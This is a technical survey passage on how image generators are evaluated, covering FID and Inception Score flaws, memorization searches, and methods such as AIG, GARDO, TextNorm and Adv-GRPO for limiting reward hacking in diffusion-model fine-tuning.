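Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, started from random static and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen class, going through all 1,000 classes in turn. The results still looked like static but had an Inception Score of 986, compared with about 63 to 66 for real ImageNet photographs. When Barratt and Sharma started from a GAN's pictures instead, the score reached 900 and the pictures looked no more natural than before.

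Small distortions in a score are harder to notice than obvious failures such as static. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 small photographs with different copies of the Inception network that were almost equally accurate as classifiers. One copy gave a score 11.5% higher than another, a gap large enough to account for some reported advances.

### Fréchet inception distance

FID does use real photographs. Inception v3 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features, just before it chooses a class. For both the real and the generated images, a program calculates the average of each feature, $\mu$, and a table, $\Sigma$, of how the features vary together. The distance between the two sets is

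$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $r$ stands for real, $g$ for generated, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ for the sum of a table's diagonal entries.

With a single feature, the FID reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature averages 5 in real photographs, with a standard deviation of 2. A generator with an average of 6 and the right standard deviation has an FID of 1, and so does one with the right average and a standard deviation of 1. The score doesn't distinguish pictures that are slightly off from pictures that are too alike. A third generator, half of whose images have a value of 3 and half a value of 7, gets a perfect 0 although it never produces anything in between.

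A generator that returned its training photographs would also score close to 0, because developers usually compute FID against the training set.

Calculating FID takes little compute but needs many images, normally 50,000 real and 50,000 generated. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that, on ImageNet, FID clearly separated generated images from real ones only with more than about 2,000 samples. FID is therefore of little use for checking the images made from one prompt.

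*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) examined which parts of a picture affect FID most and found that, in portraits, they were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for faces but has classes for seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards, and the features FID uses respond to those objects.

They then lowered FID without changing the generator or any image. They made 250,000 pictures with StyleGAN2, calculated which ones to favour so that the features would match those of the real photographs, and drew 50,000 on that basis. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 on faces and from 12.96 to 3.59 on pictures of places. The researchers could see no clear improvement in the pictures, although a drop that large should be obvious. Visible faults were about as common in the favoured faces as in the rejected ones.

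### How well FID tracks people's judgments

In the HYPE results, the GAN that fooled people most often had by far the worst FID. Truncation is probably not the whole reason, since it changed FID by less than ten points on the larger faces. Across the six face generators that Zhou and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between FID and how often people were fooled was –0.03, where –1 would be perfect agreement. Six generators are too few to establish whether the two measures agree.

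Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran a much larger test, collecting 207,000 judgments from more than 1,000 people on images from 41 generators trained on four collections of photographs. FID correlated strongly with people's error rates in telling generated images from real ones only on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four collections and tied with GANs on the fourth, yet FID often ranked them below GANs.

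FID also depends on how varied the images are, which people judging single images do not assess, so the diffusion models might have scored worse because their images were repetitive. Stein and colleagues checked this on ImageNet and found the opposite in some cases. GigaGAN, for example, had a better FID than most of the diffusion models, but its images varied less within each class.

Most of the disagreement disappeared when DINOv2, a network trained on a large, diverse set of images without class labels, replaced Inception. The formula was the same in both cases, so the main fault was in Inception's features.

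Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID dependable for following a single training run and for spotting outright failures. They trust it less for comparing generators with different designs or training methods, which is its most common use in publications. Even within one family of designs, it can miss a fault, as it did with the droplets in StyleGAN's images.

### A second judge

After a generator has trained against a judge, that judge's score is no longer good evidence about the generator. Developers can instead use a held-out judge, which played no part in training.

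Suppose training raises the first judge's score by 10 points, of which 4 reflect better pictures and 6 come from exploiting the judge's errors. If a second judge's errors were unrelated, its score would rise by about 4 points on the same scale. If it shared the errors behind 3 of those 6 points, its score would rise by about 7, and the developer would overestimate the improvement by about 3 points.

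In the resampling experiment, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose images to suit Inception, then measured the same selection with three other networks: ResNet-50, which is another ImageNet classifier; SwAV, which did not learn to classify ImageNet's categories; and CLIP, which learned from captions. The table shows how far the distance to the real photographs fell when measured with each network.

| Pictures | Inception (used to choose the images) | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
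|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 66% | 37% | 13% | 4% |
| Cats | 63% | 42% | 9% | 11% |
| Cars | 63% | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| Places | 72% | 39% | 17% | 11% |
| Dogs | 42% | 17% | 6% | 5% |

A developer who used ResNet-50 as the second judge would have seen a large improvement and probably believed it. CLIP does not seem to be just a less sensitive measure, because it recorded a drop of about 40% in another comparison by the same researchers, where the pictures had visibly improved.

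That comparison involved Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator uses a network trained on ImageNet. On faces, its FID was about the same as StyleGAN2's, but its pictures had many more distortions. Both people and the CLIP-based distance favoured StyleGAN2. Projected FastGAN probably matched it on FID because the discriminator had trained the generator to reproduce the ImageNet-related details that FID measures, though nobody intended this.

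Reward models that share an encoder have the same problem. HPS, HPS v2 and PickScore all started from CLIP, so a developer who trains against one and checks with another is using different human ratings but the same kind of network. A judge with a different base network and training data would be a better check, and a panel of people would be better still.

A held-out judge also becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use it to choose among saved versions of the generator, because they favour versions that exploit its errors. Barratt and Sharma warned of this problem with the Inception Score.

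Bai, Raffel and Lin (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, describe a contest in which two rankings of the entries were similar overall but differed near the top. Teams trained generators on 20,579 photographs of dogs, and the five best won $2,000 each. During the contest the teams saw scores based on Inception, but the final ranking used NASNet, another ImageNet classifier. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93 across all entries, but only one entry was in the top five on both. Among the best 500 legitimate entries, the average change in rank was about 95 places.

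Programs that detect generated images often fail on new generators, which limits their use as second judges of realism. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the accuracy of six ready-made detectors ranged from 49% to 75% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The detector that was 99% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 72% accurate on GPT-Image-2. If a detector fails to flag a generated picture, the picture may be realistic, or the detector may never have learned that generator's faults.

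### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety is the average distance between the features of two images, taken over every pair. A hundred images make 4,950 pairs, which a computer can compare almost instantly.

The average can mislead, though. Suppose the distance is 0 for identical images and 1 for completely different ones. A generator that makes 50 copies of one picture and 50 of a completely different one averages 0.505. A generator that makes 100 different pictures, each at a distance of 0.5 from all the others, averages 0.5, which is slightly lower than the score of the generator that made only two.

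The Vendi score, which Stein and colleagues used, avoids this by estimating the effective number of different images. A program makes a table of the similarities between all $n$ images, divides it by $n$, and calculates the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which show how many independent directions the images spread across. The score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

If similarity is one minus distance, the generator with two pictures scores 2 and the one with a hundred scores about 19.

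Either measure should compare pictures made from the same prompt or class. Stein and colleagues tested the diffusion model DiT with weak and strong guidance. Strong guidance made the pictures within each class visibly more alike, and the score within classes fell. But the score across all classes usually rose, because it mostly measured differences between classes. A developer who calculated only the overall score would have concluded that variety had improved.

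These measures also can't distinguish useful variety from noise, because random faults make pictures differ, and so does static, at least with some choices of features.

### Counting different images

Arora and Zhang's birthday-paradox test estimates how many different images a generator can make from how often a batch contains two that a person would call duplicates. If the generator can make $N$ equally likely images, the chance of a duplicate in a batch of $M$ is about

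$$1-e^{-M^2/2N}$$

A batch of 400 DCGAN faces had about an even chance of containing a duplicate. Solving the formula for $N$ gives about 115,000 faces, somewhat fewer than the 160,000 from squaring the batch size. With 115,000 faces, a batch of 640 should contain a duplicate 83% of the time, and Arora and Zhang found one in about 90% of such batches. A GAN called ALI did better. Its batches had to contain about 1,000 faces to have an even chance of a duplicate, which implies roughly 700,000 faces by the same formula.

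If a generator makes some images much more often than others, which is a separate fault, the estimate comes out too low. For example, if one picture makes up 10% of the output and the rest never repeats, a batch of 20 images will contain a duplicate about 61% of the time.

The test needs sharp images, so Arora and Zhang could not apply it properly to variational autoencoders, whose faces were too blurry for a person to tell whether two were the same. With a GAN trained on bedrooms, the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 out of 900.

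Searching for duplicates also becomes laborious when the generator is good. To have an even chance of finding a duplicate among a billion equally likely images, a developer would need to generate about 37,000 pictures and compare nearly 700 million pairs. The result is only a number, so the developer can't tell from it which kinds of images are missing.

### Finding what a generator leaves out

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for objects missing from generated images. They used a network that labels every pixel of an image as one of 336 kinds of object, and ran it on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones. Then they compared the average area that each kind of object covered. As a control, they compared two random sets of real photographs, which differed very little.

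A Progressive GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences. Among GANs trained on bedrooms, WGAN-GP generated too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN matched those well but still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. A summary distance that applies FID's formula to object areas was 428 for WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN.

To see how the objects went missing, Bau and colleagues took real photographs and searched for the closest match to each that the generator's later layers could produce. When a photograph showed a large human figure, the reconstruction usually omitted the figure entirely rather than distorting it, and showed the surrounding scene in its place.

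Human evaluators would probably not object to a church with no people in front of it. A search for duplicates would also miss the absence of people, because the churches could all be different. The object count can miss repetition, since a generator could draw the same bed every time and still cover the right area with beds. It also requires a set of real photographs with the right mixture of objects, which an open-ended text-to-image generator doesn't have.

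### Searching for copies

To test novelty, a developer can compare each generated image with its closest match in the training set. The usual measure is the root-mean-square difference between pixels, which runs from 0 for identical images to 1 for images that differ as much as possible. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, found that saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by only about 0.02 on this scale.

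A slight change of position can increase the distance far more. If a picture of black and white stripes one pixel wide shifts sideways by one pixel, every pixel switches between black and white, so the distance is 1, although nobody could see the difference. Most photographs are less extreme, but a copy with a different crop can still be far from the original. Stable Diffusion was trained on random square crops of its pictures, so a thorough search for copies would have to try every alignment.

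The search also raises false alarms. When Nasr and colleagues flagged all generated images within 0.05 of a training image, nearly all were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many photographs without being copies of any. The researchers therefore divided the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. A blue sky might be 0.06 from its nearest match and 0.07 on average from the closest 50, which gives 0.06/0.035, or 1.7. A copied car might be 0.07 from the original and 0.2 on average from the closest 50, which gives 0.07/0.1, or 0.7. The car's ratio is lower even though its distance is larger, so only the car looks like a copy.

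This correction fails if the training set contains many copies of the same picture. With 50 copies, all at a distance of 0.02 from the generated image, the ratio is 0.02/0.01, or 2, which does not suggest copying. Developers should therefore remove duplicates from the reference set first, especially because generators copy duplicated pictures most often.

Researchers now often use a copy-detection network called SSCD, which compares learned features instead of pixels. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) uses it to score each generated image against its nearest training image. According to *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), copies of only part of a picture are harder to detect than copies of the whole.

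### Tests for copying in general

Some tests give one score for the whole generator rather than identifying individual copies. The $C_T$ test checks whether generated images tend to be closer to the training photographs than new real photographs are. The AuthPct test counts a generated image as suspicious if it is closer to its nearest training photograph than that photograph is to any other training photograph.

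Stein and colleagues found that $C_T$ and AuthPct both respond to copying in a controlled experiment but are unreliable in practice. When they replaced the training photographs with others that the generators had never seen, and so could not have copied, the scores hardly changed. They suspect that $C_T$ mostly detects a lack of variety in the images, while AuthPct mostly detects realism. They recommend searching for individual copies with the corrected pixel distance, even though it takes more work.

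The dog contest also shows why one overall score isn't enough. The organisers expected cheating, so they penalised the FID of entries whose images were, on average, too close to the training photographs. They still had to read the code of the top 1,000 entries. In one method, contestants trained the discriminator only on the training photographs, then froze it and trained the generator to score well on it, with a separate input for each photograph. The program looked like an ordinary GAN but reproduced the training set. Its FID was excellent whether computed with Inception or NASNet, because a second judge doesn't expose copying if its score also improves as images get closer to the data. After a long debate, the organisers banned the method.

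Among 500 legitimate entries, those with better FIDs also made images closer to the training photographs, with a correlation above 0.95. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that unintentional copying is common. This is weak evidence of copying, because a generator that gets better at drawing dogs should also make images closer to the training photographs of dogs, even without copying any.

### How often generators copy

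Searching for copies of particular training images gives firmer figures. Nasr and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 500 pictures from the caption of each of its 350,000 most duplicated training images. They looked for groups of at least ten nearly identical pictures, then compared these with the training set. The table shows their results and one from Stein and colleagues.

| Generator | Search | Copies found |
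|---|---|---|
| 16 diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 | About a million images | 1,280 training images, about 2.5% of the collection |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images | 109 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | The 10,000 most unusual images | 0 |
| Imagen (2022) | Captions of the 1,000 most duplicated images | 23 |
| Imagen (2022) | The 500 most unusual images | 3 |
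| DiT-XL-2, trained on ImageNet | 100,000 images | No confirmed pixel-level copies; under 0.5% closely resembled a training image |

Imagen's rate of 2.3% is about 70 times Stable Diffusion's 0.03%, but the searches were not equivalent. Imagen's figure covers only the thousand most duplicated images, which are the most likely to be copied, while Stable Diffusion's also covers 349,000 less duplicated ones. The results for unusual images are better evidence that Imagen copied more. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller dataset.

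They also report that diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs. But GANs can copy too. Stein and colleagues found exact copies from most of the generators they tested on CIFAR-10, while Majhi and Bagchi found none from their small GANs. Part of the difference may come from the number of images checked, which was 100,000 per generator for Stein and colleagues and 500 per sample for Majhi and Bagchi. If one image in 10,000 is a copy, a sample of 500 has only a 5% chance of including one.

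Figures for newer commercial generators are scarce. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses ten images that Midjourney v6 appears to have memorised, but these don't show how often it memorises images. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes exact copying as "much rarer" in newer models whose developers removed duplicates from the training data. But its experiments, like those in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (November 2026), use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, both from 2022.

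Companies rarely release their training images, which makes it hard to check whether a generator has copied them. Outsiders can still make hundreds of pictures from one prompt and look for near-identical groups, as Nasr and colleagues did in the first stage of their search. But a generator that has collapsed onto one high-scoring picture would also produce such groups, even if it had copied nothing. Only a comparison with the training images can distinguish copying from collapse.

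## Ways to stop the generator exploiting the judge

If the judge's score rises while the pictures get worse, a developer can limit how far training moves the generator, make the judge harder to exploit, or keep retraining the judge. Each approach has drawbacks and misses some faults, and *PAST* (2026) still describes reward hacking in diffusion models as unresolved.

### Limiting how far the generator moves

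Clark and colleagues compared three ways of limiting the generator. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS v2 with DRaFT, their direct-gradient method, then measured the results with PickScore, which they had not used in training.

- **Early stopping.** The developer saves copies of the generator during training and uses an earlier one.
- **A KL penalty.** Each penalty weight needs its own training run.
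- **Scaling down the changes.** Multiplying DRaFT's added LoRA weights by 0 gives back the original generator, multiplying them by 1 gives the fully tuned one, and values in between give a mixture.

Scaling the weights worked best. It also takes little compute, because a developer can try many scaling factors on one finished generator. Clark and colleagues multiplied the weights by 0.75 for some of their sample pictures.

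However, the comparison covered only one generator and one pair of judges. Both judges, HPS v2 and PickScore, started from CLIP, so PickScore may share some of the errors it was supposed to reveal. Clark and colleagues also calculated the KL penalty only at the last denoising step, so a penalty on every step might have worked better.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that early stopping halts training before the collapse but doesn't address its causes. Scaling doesn't address them either, because the judge still overrates the same pictures.

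Jena and colleagues showed that scaling is itself a kind of penalty. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ for the changes, the scaled generator is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

Under simplifying assumptions, training with a penalty on distance from the original weights, with coefficient $\alpha$, would have produced this same generator. A scale of 0.75 corresponds to $\alpha=1/3$.

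Tuning their own KL penalties required much more computation. Trying eight weights for each of four combinations of generator and judge took about 1,000 hours of processor time.

Jena and colleagues argue that scaling and KL penalties share a weakness, which is that they restrain every denoising step. The early steps settle the main features of a picture, such as pose and background, and the later ones add detail. Variety therefore depends mostly on the early steps. Their own method, annealed importance guidance (AIG), runs the original and the tuned generator side by side and mixes their outputs:

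$$\gamma(t)\,f_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)+\big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f_{\text{tuned}}(x_t,t)$$

The weight $\gamma$ starts at 1, when the picture is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the end. The original generator therefore controls the composition and the tuned one controls the finish. In a study with more than 1,500 votes, 36 participants found AIG's pictures better and more varied than those from plain DRaFT. AIG's pictures matched the prompts about as well.

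AIG needs no extra training, but most steps use two networks, which roughly doubles the computation for each picture. It also leaves the later steps to the tuned generator, so it probably does little about glossy surfaces or exaggerated colour.

### Two failed attempts to preserve variety

Clark and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse into a single picture by randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor used as the reward during training. The generator still collapsed, as Jena and colleagues' proof about fixed judges would predict.

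The other attempt added a reward for differences between pictures in the same batch. To save computing, Clark and colleagues compared each picture with only one other. They measured the difference either by pixel values or by a network that estimates how different two pictures look to a person. Neither measure worked well. A large weight on the network's measure made the batch more varied but lowered the aesthetic score and produced overly stylised pictures.

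The way pictures were paired may have been part of the trouble. If the experiment used the paper's usual small-scale settings, each batch had four pictures, with prompts drawn from 45 animal names, so two paired pictures would show the same animal only about 2% of the time. The reward would mostly have encouraged differences between animals, when the problem was that pictures of the same animal looked alike.

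### GARDO

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply a KL penalty only to pictures whose scores look suspicious. At the optimum under a KL penalty, the generator has shifted probability towards pictures that the judge scores higher. They argue that when the judge ranks two pictures correctly, this shift is an improvement and the penalty only slows it down, so the penalty is useful only where the judge scores a picture too high.

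To find such pictures, GARDO compares the training judge with two others, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each picture $x$ it calculates

$$U(x)=w(x)-\frac{w_1(x)+w_2(x)}{2}$$

where $w$ is the share of the batch that the picture outscores according to the training judge, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the same shares according to the other two. Suppose a program that reads lettering ranks a picture of a shop sign above 95% of the batch, while the other judges rank it above 40% and 30%. Its $U$ is 0.95 − 0.35, or 0.60, which is a sign that the lettering is good and the rest of the picture is not.

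At first, the KL penalty applies only to the 10% of pictures with the highest $U$. That share grows by a tenth when the batch's average $U$ exceeds every value in a window of 20 earlier rounds, and shrinks by a tenth when the average falls below all of them.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a small threshold, or after 100 training steps at most. The aim is to keep an old reference model from increasingly holding back a generator that has improved. But with these replacements, the penalty limits how fast the generator moves, not how far. A run of 2,000 steps includes at least 20 replacements. If training reached its optimum before each one, a penalty of weight $b$ would restrain the generator no more than a penalty of weight $b/20$ with a fixed reference model.

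The remaining part of GARDO rewards variety. For each prompt, the generator makes 24 pictures, and a vision network called DINOv3 measures how far each one is from its nearest neighbour. If a picture scored above the group's average, GARDO multiplies its advantage by that distance. If two pictures have the same above-average score, training would reinforce one with a distance of 0.3 six times as strongly as one with a distance of 0.05. Pictures that scored below average get no adjustment, so a bad picture gains nothing by being unusual. This avoids the problem with Clark and colleagues' added term, which could reward difference at the expense of quality.

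### What GARDO achieved

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two rewards, lettering accuracy and the GenEval test. In the table, the training score is the score on the reward used in that run. HPSv3 and PickScore were not used in training. Variety is the average distance between pictures made from the same prompt.

| Training | Steps | Training score | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
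|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.58 lettering, 0.63 GenEval | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| **Lettering** | | | | | |
| No penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.15 |
| KL penalty on every picture | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without variety weighting | 600 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 22.41 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 22.31 | 21.03 |
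| **GenEval** | | | | | |
| No penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on every picture | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without variety weighting | 2,000 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, the generator learned both tasks but lost quality and variety. The ordinary KL penalty preserved quality and variety and slightly raised the HPSv3 score, but the generator learned less in the same number of steps. With GARDO, the generator learned almost as much as it did without a penalty and kept most of its quality, though its HPSv3 score on GenEval still ended below the original model's.

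The variety weighting raised variety from 19.98 to 24.95 in the GenEval run. But when He and colleagues combined GARDO with a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, variety fell by a third, from 21.84 to 14.57, though this was still better than the 11.78 they got without a penalty.

In the longer lettering run, HPSv3, PickScore and variety all fell slightly between steps 600 and 1,400. This would be expected if the generator slowly drifts as the reference model moves with it, but two measurements aren't enough to establish a trend.

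Replacing the reference model may also help the generator learn things the original could not do. He et al. trained a generator on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked it for ten. The original generator produced the right number 1% of the time, compared with 28% after training with GRPO without a penalty and 38% after training with GARDO.

He et al. also got a smaller benefit when they stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. In the lettering run without a penalty, this raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 and variety from 18.15 to 19.37.

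GARDO's two extra judges add little computation. A training step took about 49 seconds on eight processors, so 2,000 steps took roughly 27 hours. The greater limitation is that one of those judges, the LAION predictor, did worse than guessing in the artefact audit by Hong and colleagues, so GARDO is unlikely to catch duplicated limbs reliably.

### Checking the score against other prompts

Another approach is to correct the judge's score before training uses it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, proposed an early version called TextNorm. It asks the judge to score the picture for the real prompt, $c_0$, and for similar prompts with different meanings, $c_1$ to $c_m$. For "two dogs", these might include "three dogs" and "three cats". The corrected score for picture $x$ is

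$$\frac{e^{r(x,c_0)/\tau}}{e^{r(x,c_0)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{r(x,c_i)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how much small differences count.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and a picture scores 0.9 for "two dogs", 0.8 for "three dogs" and 0.2 for "three cats". Its corrected score is 0.73. Another picture also scores 0.9 for "two dogs", but only 0.4 for "three dogs". Its corrected score is 0.99, because the gap between its scores for the right and wrong numbers of dogs is larger.

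Kim and colleagues applied this to ImageReward and PickScore and combined the results. For some prompts they also subtracted a penalty when the two judges disagreed. They tested the method, called TextNorm, on 27,500 pictures that people had marked as matching or not matching their prompts. For counting prompts, PickScore had a 73% chance of ranking a matching picture above a non-matching one, compared with 81% for TextNorm. The comparison may slightly favor TextNorm, because the researchers adjusted its settings using the same collection.

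The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the corrected score, TextNorm, and had people compare the pictures. When the model was trained on a fixed set of the best-scoring pictures, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons as it lost for how well the pictures matched the prompt, and image quality was similar. With reinforcement learning, the gain in matching was larger, but image quality got worse.

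Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because their annotators had mainly judged the match to the prompt. Another possible reason is that TextNorm cancels any reward that is the same for every prompt. If the judge gives a glossy picture an extra 0.3 for every prompt, the top and bottom of the fraction in the formula are multiplied by the same factor, so the score doesn't change. This removes the reward for gloss, but it also removes any reward for sound anatomy that doesn't depend on the prompt.

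### Flattening the judge's score

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image greatly alter a classifier's answer. Their remedy is to reward a picture for the lowest score among its near neighbours instead of its own score. Searching every neighbour would take too long, so they take one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

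$$\tilde r(x)\approx r\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)$$

They set $\rho$, the size of the step, to 0.01, which is far too small a change for anyone to see.

Suppose one picture scores 0.30 and drops to 0.29 after this step. Another scores 0.32 and drops to 0.25. Ordinary training favours the second picture, but the flattened score favours the first. The second picture's higher original score is less trustworthy because it depends on details that a person would not notice.

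Kim and Sim also apply this idea to the generator. Before each update, they shift its weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then calculate the update using the shifted weights. This requires extra gradient calculations at each training step, but the judge needs no retraining.

To test the idea, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2 and measured how sharply the HPS v2 score changed around the generated images. As this sharpness rose, PickScore and ImageReward tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67 respectively. Sharpness and the two scores all changed over the same training run, so the correlations do not show that sharpness caused the declines.

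The training experiments are stronger evidence. With AlignProp, another direct-gradient method, ordinary training lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21 on one set of prompts, whereas training with the flattened score raised it to 21.53. The HPS score, which the training rewarded, also rose further, from 24.93 to 32.02, so some of the improvement may come from more effective optimisation in general, not just less exploitation of the judge.

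On Stable Diffusion 3, the gains in PickScore were 0.2 or less. In a study with 17 people, the flattened versions won 57–65% of comparisons on appearance and 57–68% on matching the prompt. Kim and Sim admit that the study was too small to be conclusive.

Flattening can remove narrow spikes in the score, but not a broad bias. If a judge overrates every picture with exaggerated colour, a tiny change to one of them barely lowers its score. The flattened score is also fixed, so training a generator to raise it without restraint still leads towards a single best picture.

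### Retraining the judge during training

Restraining the generator does not correct the judge's errors, so some researchers retrain the judge. Lampinen and colleagues retrained their judge once, on simulated ratings of the tuned generator's pictures, with mixed results. Mao and colleagues' method, Adv-GRPO, needs no new ratings. It trains the judge to prefer high-quality reference pictures to the generator's output, which turns the judge into a discriminator.

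Their main experiment used PickScore as the judge and Stable Diffusion 3 as the generator. The generator trains with the same group-based method as Flow-GRPO, on 16 pictures per prompt. Meanwhile, a program tracks the average scores of the generated and the reference pictures. If the generated ones score higher, Mao and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image network to lower

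$$L(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big[\log R_\phi(x_r)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x_g}\big[\log\big(1-R_\phi(x_g)\big)\big]$$

Here $x_r$ is a reference picture, $x_g$ is a generated one, and $R_\phi$ is the judge with parameters $\phi$. Apart from its sign, this is the 2014 GAN objective with reference pictures in place of photographs.

The trigger relies on the reference pictures being better than the generated ones. If the generator surpassed them, the judge would learn to give better pictures lower scores. Mao and colleagues report that their generated pictures outscored the references throughout training. If they measured this with the judge they were retraining, the trigger was always active and the judge behaved like an ordinary discriminator.

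In another version, the judge is a frozen vision network, DINOv2, with a small trainable part on top. It scores the picture as a whole and a random selection of patches, with a weight of 70% on the whole. For each score $h$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big[\max(0,\,1-h(x_r))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x_g}\big[\max(0,\,1+h(x_g))\big]$$

With a hinge loss, a reference picture adds to the judge's loss only if it scores below 1, and a generated one only if it scores above −1. Once all the scores are past these thresholds, pushing them further apart doesn't reduce the loss. Mao and colleagues updated this judge ten times for each generator update.

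A text reader follows a fixed rule, so it could not be retrained. The lettering experiments instead combined its score with a CLIP measure of how closely each generated picture resembles a reference picture. Their results are therefore evidence for using reference pictures, not for retraining the judge.

### How people rated the results

The Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO generators improved almost equally on the automatic scores used in training, which makes the human comparisons between them more useful. PickScore rose from 21.70 for the original generator to 22.78 with Adv-GRPO and 22.82 with Flow-GRPO, and lettering accuracy reached 91% with both. The table gives the share of human comparisons that the Adv-GRPO generator won.

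| Their generator's reward | Compared with | Judged on | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained PickScore | Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore | Image quality | 70.0% |
| Retrained PickScore | Original generator | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| Lettering and similarity to references | Flow-GRPO trained on lettering | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| Lettering and similarity to references | Original generator | Match to prompt | 77.6% |
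| Retrained DINOv2 judge | Original generator | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| Retrained DINOv2 judge | Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore | Image quality | 93.5% |
| Retrained DINOv2 judge | Flow-GRPO trained on DINO similarity | Image quality | 66.3% |

The last comparison is the best test of retraining, because both generators used reference pictures and the same kind of vision network. Flow-GRPO used a fixed measure of similarity to the references, while Adv-GRPO used a judge that kept learning. The 66.3% result suggests that retraining helps, but less than the more striking figures suggest.

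Retraining PickScore did not remove all its biases. The evaluators preferred the new generator's aesthetics to the original's, but its image quality was still somewhat worse. The generator trained with the DINOv2 judge improved on the original in image quality, aesthetics and how well its images matched the prompt.

Mao and colleagues made the reference pictures for these comparisons with another image generator, Qwen-Image, rather than using photographs. They made eight for each prompt. The judge has no standard of realism apart from the references, so it learned to reward resemblance to Qwen-Image. If Qwen-Image's pictures have the "AI look", the judge will reward that too. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, and the generator learned to make anime.

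The Qwen-Image pictures also gave Adv-GRPO information that Flow-GRPO lacked when it trained on PickScore or lettering alone, so some of the improvement may come from imitating a better generator. Mao and colleagues partly tested this by training the generator directly on reference pictures. People preferred the version with the DINOv2 judge more than 70% of the time on both quality and aesthetics. Adv-GRPO is therefore better than plain imitation, but only a run with real photographs would show whether it makes pictures more realistic.

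Using photographs would also bring back more of a GAN's problems. A discriminator can memorise a small reference set. Mao and colleagues report that 200 reference pictures worked about as well as 1,000, but they judged this by similarity to the references and by eye, so the result doesn't rule out memorisation.

### Choosing a remedy

Developers should first try the remedies that need no new training. They can compare earlier copies of the generator, several scales of the LoRA weights and, if the images lack variety, AIG. People or a judge with a different base network should choose among the results. If every version is either too close to the original or visibly faulty, the developer has to train again, using the fault to decide what to change.

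| Symptom | What to try | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Good pictures early in training, worse ones later | An earlier copy, or smaller LoRA weights | The judge's errors, which will return with more training |
| Pictures from one prompt share a pose or layout | AIG, or GARDO's variety weighting | Glossy surfaces and other faults of detail |
| The training judge ranks some pictures far above where other judges rank them | GARDO's selective penalty | Errors that the judges share |
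| Attractive pictures with the wrong objects or number | TextNorm | Poor image quality, which may get worse |
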